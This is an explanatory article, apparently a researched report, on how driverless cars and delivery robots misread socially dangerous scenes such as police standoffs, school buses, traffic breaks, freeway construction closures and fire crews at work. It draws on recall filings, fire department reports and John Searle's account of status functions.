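# How autonomous vehicles and robots fail in scenes that are dangerous for social reasons

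## What makes a scene dangerous for social reasons?

A scene is dangerous for social reasons when the danger comes from what people are doing there and what they have a right to demand of passing traffic. Police may be arresting an armed man, a fire crew may be at work, or a school bus may be letting children off. A car with good sensors can avoid many collisions by measuring where everything is and how fast it is moving, but these scenes can be dangerous even when the lane ahead is clear. Driverless cars have repeatedly misread them. Such cars run on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within a set area and set conditions. A robotaxi is a driverless car for hire. Waymo, an American company, runs robotaxis in Austin, Phoenix and San Francisco, among other cities.

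On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no divider. The weather was clear and the road dry, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out (the hinged signs that swing from the driver's side), and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. A Waymo robotaxi stopped, then drove past with the arms still extended. It was one of six vehicles that passed the bus, and there was no crash. If the bus had been empty and had stopped without its lights or stop arms on so the driver could check a tyre, an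 oncoming car would have had the same open lane and could have driven on.

Suppose two side streets are equally wide and empty, but one has police tape across it at bumper height. The tape is too weak to stop a car. A survey accurate to the millimetre would record the tape, but a driver has to know what police do and why they string tape across roads to understand that the street is closed.

A physical hazard is a danger that a driver or a machine can recognize from the positions, shapes and motions of things. A social hazard depends on people's roles, purposes, rights or intentions, and it can exist where the path is physically clear. Both usually lead to physical harm, such as a child being run over or a car being caught in gunfire, but they differ in the evidence that reveals the danger.

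A stopped school bus with flashing lights is a physical hazard in a statistical sense, because the lights predict children stepping into the road. A system that had learned only this correlation would behave well on most mornings. But the duty to stop doesn't depend on whether a child is in view. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, a driver may not go on until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals, or the visual signal ends.

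### Four kinds of social hazard

A closed scene is a space that traffic could physically enter but that someone with authority has closed with tape, cones, vehicles, lights or orders. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026), from the small local news site The Phoenix Focal, describes a driverless car that drove through the tape around a crash investigation.

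Someone else can also temporarily have priority on an empty stretch of road. An ambulance coming up behind with its siren on has priority in the lane ahead over the cars already in it. Children at a school bus have similar priority on the road in front of them.

Some scenes also involve directives, which are instructions that a person gives on the spot by gesture, voice or the position of a vehicle. Directives may override ordinary traffic rules. In a traffic break, for example, highway patrol officers slow and hold traffic behind their cars while someone clears a hazard further on. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a traffic break on a California freeway on November 6, 2026, in which a robotaxi edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until officers closed it. A system that looks only for free space would treat such an opening as a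 way through.

The remaining kind of danger comes from people who mean harm. A man who steps in front of a car so that a friend can rob the passenger looks like any other pedestrian until the last moment. Documented cases with a proven motive are harder to find than hypothetical ones. The closest is probably in *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026), which reports that officers stopped a robotaxi and arrested two young riders who had a loaded rifle. Their intent is unclear, but any danger was unrelated to traffic.

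The kinds overlap. A traffic break is a directive that also closes a road, and a bus driver who waves a car on uses a directive to lift a reservation.

### Hard cases

As a rough test, a scene is dangerous for social reasons if the danger would disappear without the people's rights, roles and plans, even with every object in the same place. In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) sorts facts in a similar way, by whether they could have existed without any conscious agents, and he warns that his test is also only rough.

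A flooded road is clearly a physical hazard, because deep water will stall a car no matter who is nearby, although the danger is hard to judge when the surface hides the depth. Once an official puts a barricade and a "road closed" sign in front of the water, the hazard becomes partly social, because the closure also applies to the driver of a truck tall enough to get through. Debris is also a physical hazard, but on the California freeway, officers responded to the debris and created a second hazard some distance before it.

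The danger of a line of cones by itself is almost purely social, since hitting a cone does a car no harm. In practice, cones often guard a trench or a crew at work, so most real lines of cones are dangerous for both social and physical reasons. Guidance in Caltrans' *TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* (2026), part of California's manual of traffic devices, allows cones along a straight run to be as many feet apart as twice the speed limit in miles per hour, or up to 70 feet on a 35 mph street. A car that treats each cone as an obstacle will correctly avoid the cones but steer between two of them into the closed lane.

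Whether a vehicle should drive round a parked fire engine can depend on what the crew is doing, as well as on the physical obstacle. With no crew about, the engine is a large stationary truck, and the vehicle should go round it. When a crew is at work, doing the same can be dangerous, because firefighters step backwards without looking and may need the gap beside the engine for a hose.

### Why a cone has force without being a barrier

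A traffic cone keeps thousands of cars out of a lane even though it has almost no strength. Traffic engineers make cones weak on purpose. Caltrans requires them to be made of a material that a vehicle can strike without damage. It requires drums, the larger striped barrels, to be lightweight and deformable, and forbids metal ones. According to the Caltrans manual, drums "give the appearance of being formidable obstacles" and so command respect. By contrast, the federal chapter *Other TTC Zone Design Features and Safety Devices* (TTC is temporary traffic control) requires crews to connect the segments of a temporary traffic barrier, because the barrier depends on their combined strength.

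Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it decays until only a line of stones remains, but everyone still treats the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. The stones now keep people out only because people accept that the stones have a certain status. Searle calls this a status function and gives its general form as "X counts as Y in context C".

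For a traffic cone, X is a piece of orange plastic, Y is the edge of a closed lane, and C, the context, is a public road where someone with the authority to do so has placed the cone. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the federal manual of traffic devices, gives responsibility for such devices to the body or official with jurisdiction, or to the owner of a private road open to the public. The same cone on a shop shelf does not close a lane, so a machine that recognises cones perfectly can identify X but still needs C to infer Y. The formula can also be applied repeatedly: plastic counts as a traffic device, a row of such devices counts as a closure, and driving through a closure counts as an offence.

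Context can include the layout of the road. If East Oltorf Street had a concrete barrier down the middle, drivers on the far side would no longer have to stop for a school bus, even with its lights flashing and stop arms out, because the Texas Transportation Code exempts traffic on a separate roadway. A left-turn lane alone does not make the roadways separate.

Accepting a status means accepting rights and obligations, which Searle calls deontic powers. These give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want, such as a driver's reason to wait behind a stop arm when nobody is on the pavement. Nothing in a person's body shows that he is a police officer, so societies add what Searle calls status indicators, such as uniforms. These indicators help a driverless car a great deal, but they are sometimes missing. A plain-clothes officer has the status without the uniform, and an evacuation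 order can close a street before anyone has put out cones. The street closure resembles the cases, such as corporations, where Searle finds a status with no underlying physical object.

People can also gain status on the spot, without any prior rule. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle imagines a group that makes Sally its boss by putting off every decision until she arrives. Similarly, when someone walks into a junction after a crash and starts waving cars through, drivers temporarily treat that bystander as being in charge, whether or not the bystander has legal authority.

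A car may not need to understand all of this to respond correctly. Searle gives the example of his dog, which can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown. Someone could train the dog to bark whenever a man with a ball crosses the line, and on Searle's account it would still have no idea of a touchdown. Engineers could reply that barking at the right moments is all they want. That seems right for stop arms, which look much alike and always carry the same duty. The reply is weaker for the bystander at the junction, who matches no standard pattern, and part of the debate over world models is about how far trained responses can generalize.

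Searle's account does not cover people who mean harm. A robber is dangerous because of an intention, which exists whether or not anybody recognises it, and not because of a special status that others accept.

### Driving as a social activity

Drivers deal with one another socially even when no officer or bus is present. Barry Brown and Eric Laurier's *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017) used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to study how drivers communicate through their cars' movements and interpret those of other cars. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes one clip in which the self-driving car creeps into a four-way stop, which human drivers do to tell others to wait. It doesn't creep far enough, and the other driver misses the message. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) argues that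 drivers combine small elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

Some of these practices break the written rules. Melissa Cefkin and Erik Vinkhuyzen's *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes "piggybacking", in which a driver at a four-way stop jumps the queue by closely following a car that has priority, and others tolerate it. *Overtaking as an interactional achievement* (Deppermann, Laurier and Mondada, 2018) uses video recorded in seven countries and treats traffic as a moral order, in which cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians have different entitlements, some from the traffic code and some from local custom.

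The best-known failure comes from a study by Brown, Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen of 18 hours of YouTube footage, retold in the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). A family of four is waiting to cross a residential street, and as a self-driving car slows down, the parents wave it on. The car stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family gives up waiting and starts to cross, the car starts too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The footage shows how this happens but not how often, because enthusiasts chose what to upload, and the cars in it are now several years old. Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode" and that "stopping is not always the safe option".

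Most of this research concerns road users who are roughly equals, and engineers have adopted a similar idea. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines social interaction in traffic as a feedback loop in which each road user considers the actions and future reactions of its neighbours. That definition suits a merge or a four-way stop, but it doesn't account for authority, such as that of a police officer whose raised hand overrides a green light. A car that handles four-way stops very well could still drive through barrier tape.

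### What goes on inside the car, and what counts as a failure

In the textbook design, perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Behaviour prediction forecasts what other road users will do next, and the planner chooses the car's path based on goals, rules and risks. A world model is the system's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen next and what its own actions would cause. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body. The NTSB explains that a Level 4 system does all of the driving, but only within specific areas or conditions, and must be able to stop the car safely without a driver's help. A person elsewhere may still give the car information or advice, which is called remote assistance, while the car keeps driving itself.

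A system can miss a social hazard at any of these points. Perception may register police tape as a thin, unimportant object. Prediction may correctly forecast that a bus will stay where it is, and the planner may then treat the bus as something to pass. The car then breaks the law even though each component has performed its own task correctly.

Safety engineers call this kind of problem a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), deals with the hazards that such insufficiencies cause, even in systems that may have no faults. A fault is something like a loose cable or a crashed processor, and an older series, ISO 26262, covers those. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the design or its performance, so the system works as built but what was built does not cover the situation. The specification is insufficient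 if nobody ever specified what a car should do about police tape. If the specification covers tape but the cameras cannot pick it out at night, the performance is insufficient. ISO lists "divergent human expectations" among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour, which describes the waving family rather well. The standard also covers remote assistance wherever it can lead to a safety hazard, so engineers have to examine the people who advise a car from a distant office as part of the system.

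## Why do driverless cars enter police operations and closed roads?

In the documented cases, the car had a clear path in front of it, and the signs that the path was closed were incomplete, improvised or outweighed by something else in the car's software. Waymo has given the US regulator a written explanation of why its cars drove into freeway construction zones. But the only evidence about its cars' encounters with police is videos and short statements, so any account of what the software was doing in those cases is partly guesswork.

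### An arrest in Los Angeles

At about 3:40 a.m. one day in late November 2025, Los Angeles police officers were arresting the driver of a white pickup truck after a stolen-vehicle chase. ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025) places the arrest at First Street and Broadway. Several police cars blocked the intersection with lights and sirens on. The driver lay face down on the road while officers pointed guns at him and gave him instructions, according to Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff*, which relays an NBC News report on the video.

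A Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger drove into an apparent police standoff with the driver of a pickup. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) reports the company's account that the car reached a street blocked by police vehicles, then turned into an unblocked area where other vehicles were travelling. Video shows the car turning left and passing the pickup. Officers shouted at it to leave, and it slowed, signalled right and kept moving through the intersection. Futurism's *Coming Through* describes the car slowing to a crawl and moving towards the kerb near the suspect while an officer yelled "Go to your left!" Waymo said the car was in the area for no more than 15 seconds. Nobody was hurt, and police took the pickup's driver into custody.

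News reports give different days for the incident. El-Bawab and colleagues give early Friday, November 28; *Driverless Cab Drives Past Police Standoff While Suspect Is On The Ground* (2025) gives Sunday, November 30; *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene* (2025) gives Monday; and Futurism gives Tuesday. Friday is probably right, since that date comes from Waymo, which should know where its car was. The video went online the following Monday, which would explain the later dates in stories based on it.

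The police said that the car's arrival did not affect their tactics and that officers blocked off traffic only after it had driven through. This supports Waymo's claim that the street was open, and the police had no obvious reason to make excuses for the car. Futurism also reports that the car ran a red light, which would make part of the episode an ordinary traffic violation. Neither the police nor Waymo mentioned a red light in the statements that reporters quoted.

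A street that police have not yet blocked may still be unsafe. The police cars on one street, the guns and the man on the ground were all signs of a single operation, and any gunfire could have reached the open street. Most people who saw these signs would want to stay away, although Waymo says other drivers were also using the open street. It is unclear how close those drivers came to the suspect.

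The software may have treated the police cars as a blockage on one street and looked for a way round them, as it should for a broken-down lorry. When the car later moved towards the kerb, it may have been following the usual rule in California that drivers pull over to the right and stop for an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on. Here, pulling over would have left the car beside a man at whom several officers were aiming. Both explanations are guesses, because Waymo said only that it learns from "unusual events like this one".

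The Los Angeles police have a 24-hour hotline for resolving problems with Waymo, but the event lasted only 15 seconds, too little time for anyone to use the hotline effectively. Since July 2026, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, California has required companies to run an emergency line on which first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, which is still twice as long as the event lasted.

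An earlier case in the same city involved a delivery robot about the size of a shopping trolley, which carries food along the pavement. In September 2022, a Serve Robotics robot reached police tape near Hollywood High School, where officers were responding to a report of a shooting that turned out to be false. Video shows a bystander lifting the tape and the robot rolling under it and through the scene. The bystander removed the only physical barrier but had no authority to reopen the scene. Nobody lifted the tape for the Phoenix robotaxi that drove through it at a crash investigation.

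### A traffic break on Interstate 280

On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers used a traffic break to clear debris from northbound Interstate 280, near John Daly Boulevard at the southern edge of San Francisco. They held vehicles behind their patrol cars so that the road ahead emptied. A traffic break needs no cones, tape or signs. The closure begins at the patrol cars and can move along the freeway with them.

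A Waymo robotaxi came up from behind. According to Maxwell, the video shows it speeding past other traffic and coming dangerously close to a patrol car. The robotaxi then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. It edged towards an opening and paused, and an officer swerved into the gap. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the car was briefly on the shoulder of the freeway before police blocked it. It finally rejoined the line of traffic. Maxwell dates the event to the day a television station shared the clip.

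Potter reports that, according to the highway patrol, several officers used their cars to stop the robotaxi, and the agency had no contact with Waymo before or after. The officers therefore had to enforce the closure physically, at some risk to themselves, against a car with no driver they could tell to stop.

The turn signal suggests that the car was planning an ordinary lane change. If so, its software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. Passing two slow cars on a freeway is usually legal and safe when there is a gap beside them, and a system could predict the patrol cars' movements perfectly and still plan to pass. To stay back, it would have needed to take into account that the officers were driving slowly to keep everyone behind them. The car's hesitation in the video could mean that the software detected emergency vehicles and became more cautious, or just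 that the gap was narrow.

A traffic break also empties the road beyond the patrol cars, which other vehicles are not supposed to enter. The better the break works, the emptier that road becomes, and a planner that rewards progress and clear space will favour it.

### Thirteen drives into freeway construction zones

The evidence about construction zones is much better because Waymo had to file a recall, a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a vehicle or its software has a safety defect. Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The first events covered by the recall happened the following spring.

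NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own description of the defect, covers 3,871 vehicles that ran the company's fifth-generation automated driving system and could drive on freeways without a human driver. On April 11, 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place to improve its awareness of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 its safety board decided to recall the vehicles.

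Elliot Slade was riding in one of the Bay Area cars, about five minutes into a trip along Highway 101. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". He says in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". Police followed the car. One passenger's impressions are weak evidence about software, but the acceleration he described matches the recall, which describes cars that "enter and drive at speed" in construction zones.

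Waymo told the regulator that in the Bay Area events, its automated driving system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It did not say what the other hazards were or how many of the seven cars were affected by each cause. For Phoenix, the company wrote that the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs.

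### How a car can detect a closure and still drive into it

The two causes are easier to understand with a simplified model of the planner. Suppose a car is approaching a line of cones and has to decide whether to stay in its lane or move into the coned-off one. Let *p* be the probability, according to its software, that the other lane is closed. Let *C* be the penalty that the planner assigns to driving in a closed lane, and *H* the penalty for staying where it is, perhaps because a lorry ahead is braking hard. The car will change lanes whenever

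*p* × *C* < *H*.

If *C* is 100 and *H* is 20, the car will enter the coned-off lane only when the software puts the chance of a closure below 20%. If the closure is real, the car has failed to recognise the zone. If the lorry then brakes harder and *H* rises to 60, the car will enter the lane even when the software puts the chance of a closure at 50%, because avoiding the lorry has taken priority. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner is surely far more complicated, but the model shows why "and/or" is a reasonable description, because moderate doubt about the closure and a moderate risk from something else can together produce an error that neither would have produced alone.

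A car should sometimes enter a closed lane, so *C* shouldn't be so large that it never does. If the choice is between hitting a stopped car at 60 miles an hour and swerving through some cones into an empty lane, a good driver swerves. Treating every cone as proof of a closure would also cause trouble, because crews sometimes leave cones standing after the work has finished, and a car that brakes hard on a freeway for no reason may get hit from behind. The difficult part is deciding how much weight the planner should give a closure relative to other dangers.

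In May, the cars drove between the cones, so their sensors may well have located each one accurately. Waymo's account doesn't make clear whether the software also recognized that the cones together closed the lane.

### The fix and the repeat

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. According to the recall report, the new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards. It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a zone, leaving more time to avoid workers if the car has wrongly entered a work site. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones. Waymo also changed its operations to spot planned construction in advance and make more remote assistance available if a car still entered a zone.

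Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and finished on June 29. It told NHTSA in its recall report that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives late July. Waymo may have restored the service in stages, but the recall report is the more direct source for when it began.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. According to Rivers, Waymo listed eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6 in a new recall, and three more on November 9. It reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

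The summer update's effect is hard to judge from these figures. The first recall lists 13 events over about five weeks in the spring, and the second lists 11 over a similar period in the autumn. The fleet had grown by then, and the number of freeway miles in each period is not public. The spring list may also be incomplete, since Waymo wrote that its safety committee had considered "these and other events". The update could therefore have lowered the rate of events per mile considerably, but it did not solve the problem.

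It is also unclear whether the cars in autumn made the same error as those in spring. Waymo attributed the new events to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but this does not explain why the cars did so. The software may still have been setting the wrong priorities, or the update may have handled the kinds of closure Waymo had seen in spring and missed others. The kind of closure had already differed between the Phoenix and Bay Area events. Measures aimed at planned, signposted closures did not prevent seven cars from driving between cones a month later.

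The events also come in clusters. If the three Burlingame cars are among the eight, then 18 of the 24 events in the two recalls happened on four days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they pass the same closure. Human drivers also miss signs, but they vary in what they notice, so one driver's mistake is usually a poor guide to what the next driver will do. A fleet has the advantage that the company can use the first car's error to warn the others. But five cars were involved on one day in April and seven on one day in May, so any such warning came too late or did not work.

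### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo on November 11 from operating or testing them on any California freeway. It said Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers were present. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the traffic break on Interstate 280 had also contributed to the order, and that the new incidents came after the May events had already led to restrictions and corrective actions.

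The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, the DMV wants proof that the company's cars can recognise and react safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and anything else they may meet within their operational design domain (the places and conditions in which the ADS is supposed to work). This test is broader than the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard", which mentioned only construction zones. A car that stayed out of coned-off lanes but still tried to overtake patrol cars in a traffic break would presumably fail it. The DMV will review Waymo's measures before deciding, but has given no timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

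The order applies only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued, and so did freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo correctly said that nobody was hurt in the episodes, but its description of them as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to reconcile with its own recall filings. It also responded more slowly than in May, when it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a work site. This time, cars were still entering closed freeway lanes on November 9, four days after the Burlingame incursion.

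Waymo filed the new recall, numbered 26E086, on November 19. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and includes the sixth-generation ADS as well as the fifth. As of November 30, 2026, Waymo had no final remedy, and its cars were staying off freeways. Also on November 19, Waymo filed a separate recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand at intersections, for which it had already finished the software update.

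### Empty road as a misleading sign

In all of these cases the vehicle had open road to drive into, and in several the closure itself had cleared that road. Cones empty a lane, patrol cars empty a freeway, and a late-night arrest clears the street around it. Human drivers often treat an unexpectedly empty road as a warning. A driver in heavy traffic who sees an empty lane alongside will usually wonder why nobody is using it.

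The signs of closure were weak in different ways. In Los Angeles the police had blocked only part of the scene, and in Hollywood a bystander had lifted the tape. On Interstate 280 officers used moving cars to improvise a closure. In the Bay Area there were cones, but the software may at least sometimes have given more weight to another hazard. Phoenix fits this pattern least, because ramp closure signs are standard, official and written in plain words. Missing them looks more like an ordinary recognition failure than a failure to interpret an ambiguous scene.

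Highway agencies plan most construction, so an operator can learn about a closure beforehand and route its cars around it, provided that the agency's information is accurate and the crew keeps to the schedule. Operators can't map an arrest or a traffic break in advance, so the car has to use its sensors to recognize that people are closing the road, often within a few seconds and before they have finished.

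## Why do driverless cars get in the way of ambulances and fire crews?

Driverless cars obstruct emergency crews through two opposite errors. Some drive into a scene where firefighters or paramedics are already working, much as others have driven into closed lanes. Others stop, as a cautious driver might, but block the path of a fire engine or ambulance. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* quotes a July 2026 letter in which the US regulator complained to developers about both errors.

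Both errors appear early in San Francisco firefighters' incident reports. On the night of June 12, 2022, a driverless car on Anza Street came to water-filled hoses lying across the road at a building fire. It stopped, then drove over them at 10 to 15 miles an hour, according to the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023) reports. Two months earlier, at about four in the morning, a garbage truck was blocking the lane of a fire engine on its way to a fire. The engine would normally have gone round, but a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, came the other way and stopped beside the truck. The engine was stuck until the garbage collector ran back and moved the truck. The fire reached three alarms, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) later told the state in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023).

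The car on Anza Street should have stayed where it was or turned round, and the one beside the garbage truck should have kept moving. This is awkward for engineers because a car that hesitates more around flashing lights will probably crush fewer hoses but block more streets.

### Why a cautious stop can block an ambulance

When an automated driving system (ADS) can't carry on, it falls back to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. On a wide road the car can usually reach the kerb first, but if parked cars line both sides of the street, it stops in its lane. A car may also stop in its lane because it is yielding to a siren, waiting for advice from a remote employee, or unable to find a path that its software rates as safe. A firefighter often can't tell from looking at the car why it has stopped.

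Stopping is nearly always a good choice if the only aim is to avoid a crash, since a stationary car rarely hits anyone. But it can delay other people. Suppose a driverless car is blocking an ambulance, and backing into a driveway carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of scraping a parked car, while staying put carries no risk of a collision. Planning software that counts only collisions will keep the car where it is, however long the ambulance waits, even though giving modest weight to the delay would be enough to make it choose the driveway. Software that counts the delay but undervalues it will also be biased toward staying put.

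The usual rule when a siren approaches is to pull over to the right and stop. When there is no room on the right, human drivers improvise by rolling forward to the next driveway, reversing round a corner or edging through a red light. A San Francisco fire officer who read the garbage-truck report in April 2022 added a note saying they had long expected two self-driving cars to block an engine by waiting side by side at a red light that neither would cross.

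A driverless car can also get stuck when it stops for a fire engine's flashing lights, because the engine can't get past and so the lights stay on. On June 15, 2023, a Waymo robotaxi stopped on Interstate 280 as a fire engine approached with its lights on, and the crew switched them off so that the car would drive on. Another crew tried the same thing nine days later, when a Waymo car met their engine head-on in a narrow street. That car still didn't move, so the lights are only part of the explanation. Waymo's support team couldn't back it up remotely, and the crew then had to reverse out to answer a call about an unconscious patient.

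### What San Francisco's firefighters recorded

By August 8, 2023, the fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2023). These are seven of the cases from that year in which a car delayed a crew.

| Date | What the crew was doing | What the car did | Delay | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | A battalion chief was driving to a call | Waymo car turned across the chief's path and stopped | About 1 minute | The car pulled over |
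| April 25 | A ladder truck was answering an alarm | Waymo car stopped 10 feet in front of it on a single-lane street | Not recorded | The truck backed out and took another street |
| May 4 | An engine was leaving its station for a building alarm | A driverless car stopped in front of the station door | About 3 minutes, until a chief cancelled the call | The car left once the engine had backed in |
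| June 5 | An engine was leaving for an urgent medical call | Waymo car blocked the door, and its passenger walked away | Over 2 minutes | The car moved after a remote employee tried to override it |
| June 7 | The same station had another medical call | Waymo car blocked the door again | Over 8 minutes | Waymo put the car into manual mode |
| June 15 | A rescue truck was going to a medical call | Waymo car stopped in a narrow street and its three occupants got out | About 4 minutes | The truck backed out and took another street |
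| July 14 | A ladder truck was arriving at a burning apartment building | Cruise car stood in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on | The crew waited 30 seconds | The truck moved, and then the car drove off |

In four of the seven cases, the fire crew gave way. The July case was probably the most dangerous. Flames were coming out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied building, and the Cruise car blocked both places where the truck could have raised its ladder.

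Firefighters could do little to move the cars. On April 29, a Waymo representative told a crew that it could not access a car blocking a narrow street and would have to wait for a technician. On May 9, a Waymo car stopped behind a ladder truck that was backing into its station. The attendant could not reverse the car and would not let the firefighter drive it, and the window began to close while the firefighter was still leaning in. Crews improvised by putting wheel chocks under tyres, folding in a sensor, and in one case setting a traffic cone on the bonnet.

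The reports also describe many cars driving into scenes where crews were working. In January 2023, a firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it driving towards hoses at a house fire, after shouting and banging on the bonnet had failed. During a hose drill in April, another Cruise car stopped at the firefighters' cones, then drove between them and through the jet of water. At a fire on Sacramento Street six days later, a Cruise car kept edging towards firefighters and their hoses until the crew chocked a front wheel. A remote operator needed 8 to 10 minutes to back it out. In June, a Waymo car that had been about to cross a hose drove over a chock, made a U-turn and left.

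Several of these cars stopped at the right place and then drove on. The software may have detected something unusual, waited, and then classified a hose or a gap between cones as physically passable. That may have been correct, since a hose is only a few inches high, but firefighters may depend on the water in it, and running over it can damage the equipment. When a Cruise car ran over hoses outside a fire station on May 9, a fire official put the damage at several thousand dollars.

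During a storm on March 21, 2023, two Cruise cars missed both a social sign of danger, a street closure, and the physical danger itself, a low wire. Falling trees had brought down overhead trolley wires on Clay Street, and firefighters had closed the block with caution tape and warning boards. The cars drove through the tape, caught a wire on their roof equipment and dragged it uphill through a second line of tape before the tension stopped them. Two Cruise employees had to come and back the cars down half a block. The wire could have been live if the transit agency had not already cut the power.

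The reports are good evidence of what happened in the street, but not of how often it happened. Crews wrote them only when something went wrong, and in late April 2023 a senior officer who suspected under-reporting told battalion chiefs to make sure crews filed them, which may explain some of the later increase. The reports also can't show what the software perceived. Cruise told Mission Local that it was "constantly improving our technology" and had a great relationship with the fire department.

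One of the most serious allegations may have been wrong. The San Francisco Fire Department reported that two stopped Cruise cars delayed an ambulance on August 14, 2023. The ambulance was carrying a pedestrian who had been hit by a car and who died soon after reaching hospital. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) reported the claim, which Cruise denied. According to TechSpot, a police vehicle was also in the way. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, now lists the incident under a title stating that later reports cleared Cruise.

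### The collision with a fire truck

Three days later, shortly after 10 p.m. on August 17, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger entered the intersection of Turk and Polk streets on a green light, and a fire truck hit it. Fortune (2023) reports that police said the truck had its lights and siren on. An ambulance took the passenger away with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe.

According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), the car identified the siren as soon as it was distinguishable from background noise, and the truck almost as soon as it came into view. But buildings hid the cross street until the last moment. The truck had also moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light, which made its path harder for the car to forecast. The car predicted a collision and braked, but too late to avoid it.

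If that account is right, the car's perception worked and the weakness was in its prediction and planning. Ordinary vehicles seldom drive on the wrong side of the road and through a red light, but a fire truck on an emergency call may do both. A driver who hears a siren but can't see its source has good reason to slow down, even at a green light. The evidence is thin, because the account comes from a preliminary analysis that Cruise published the day after the crash, but the company's later changes are consistent with it. Cruise improved its forecasts of whether a fire truck would run a red light, and it made its cars slow to 70% of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren, before any emergency vehicle was visible. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 70% of the limit needs about half the distance to brake to a stop as one at the limit (0.7² = 0.49).

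Cruise also said that its cars had more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. Most encounters passed without trouble, although the figure presumably includes many in which an emergency vehicle simply drove past.

Cruise halved its fleet after the crash, as KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, a fallback manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

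### Austin and Dallas

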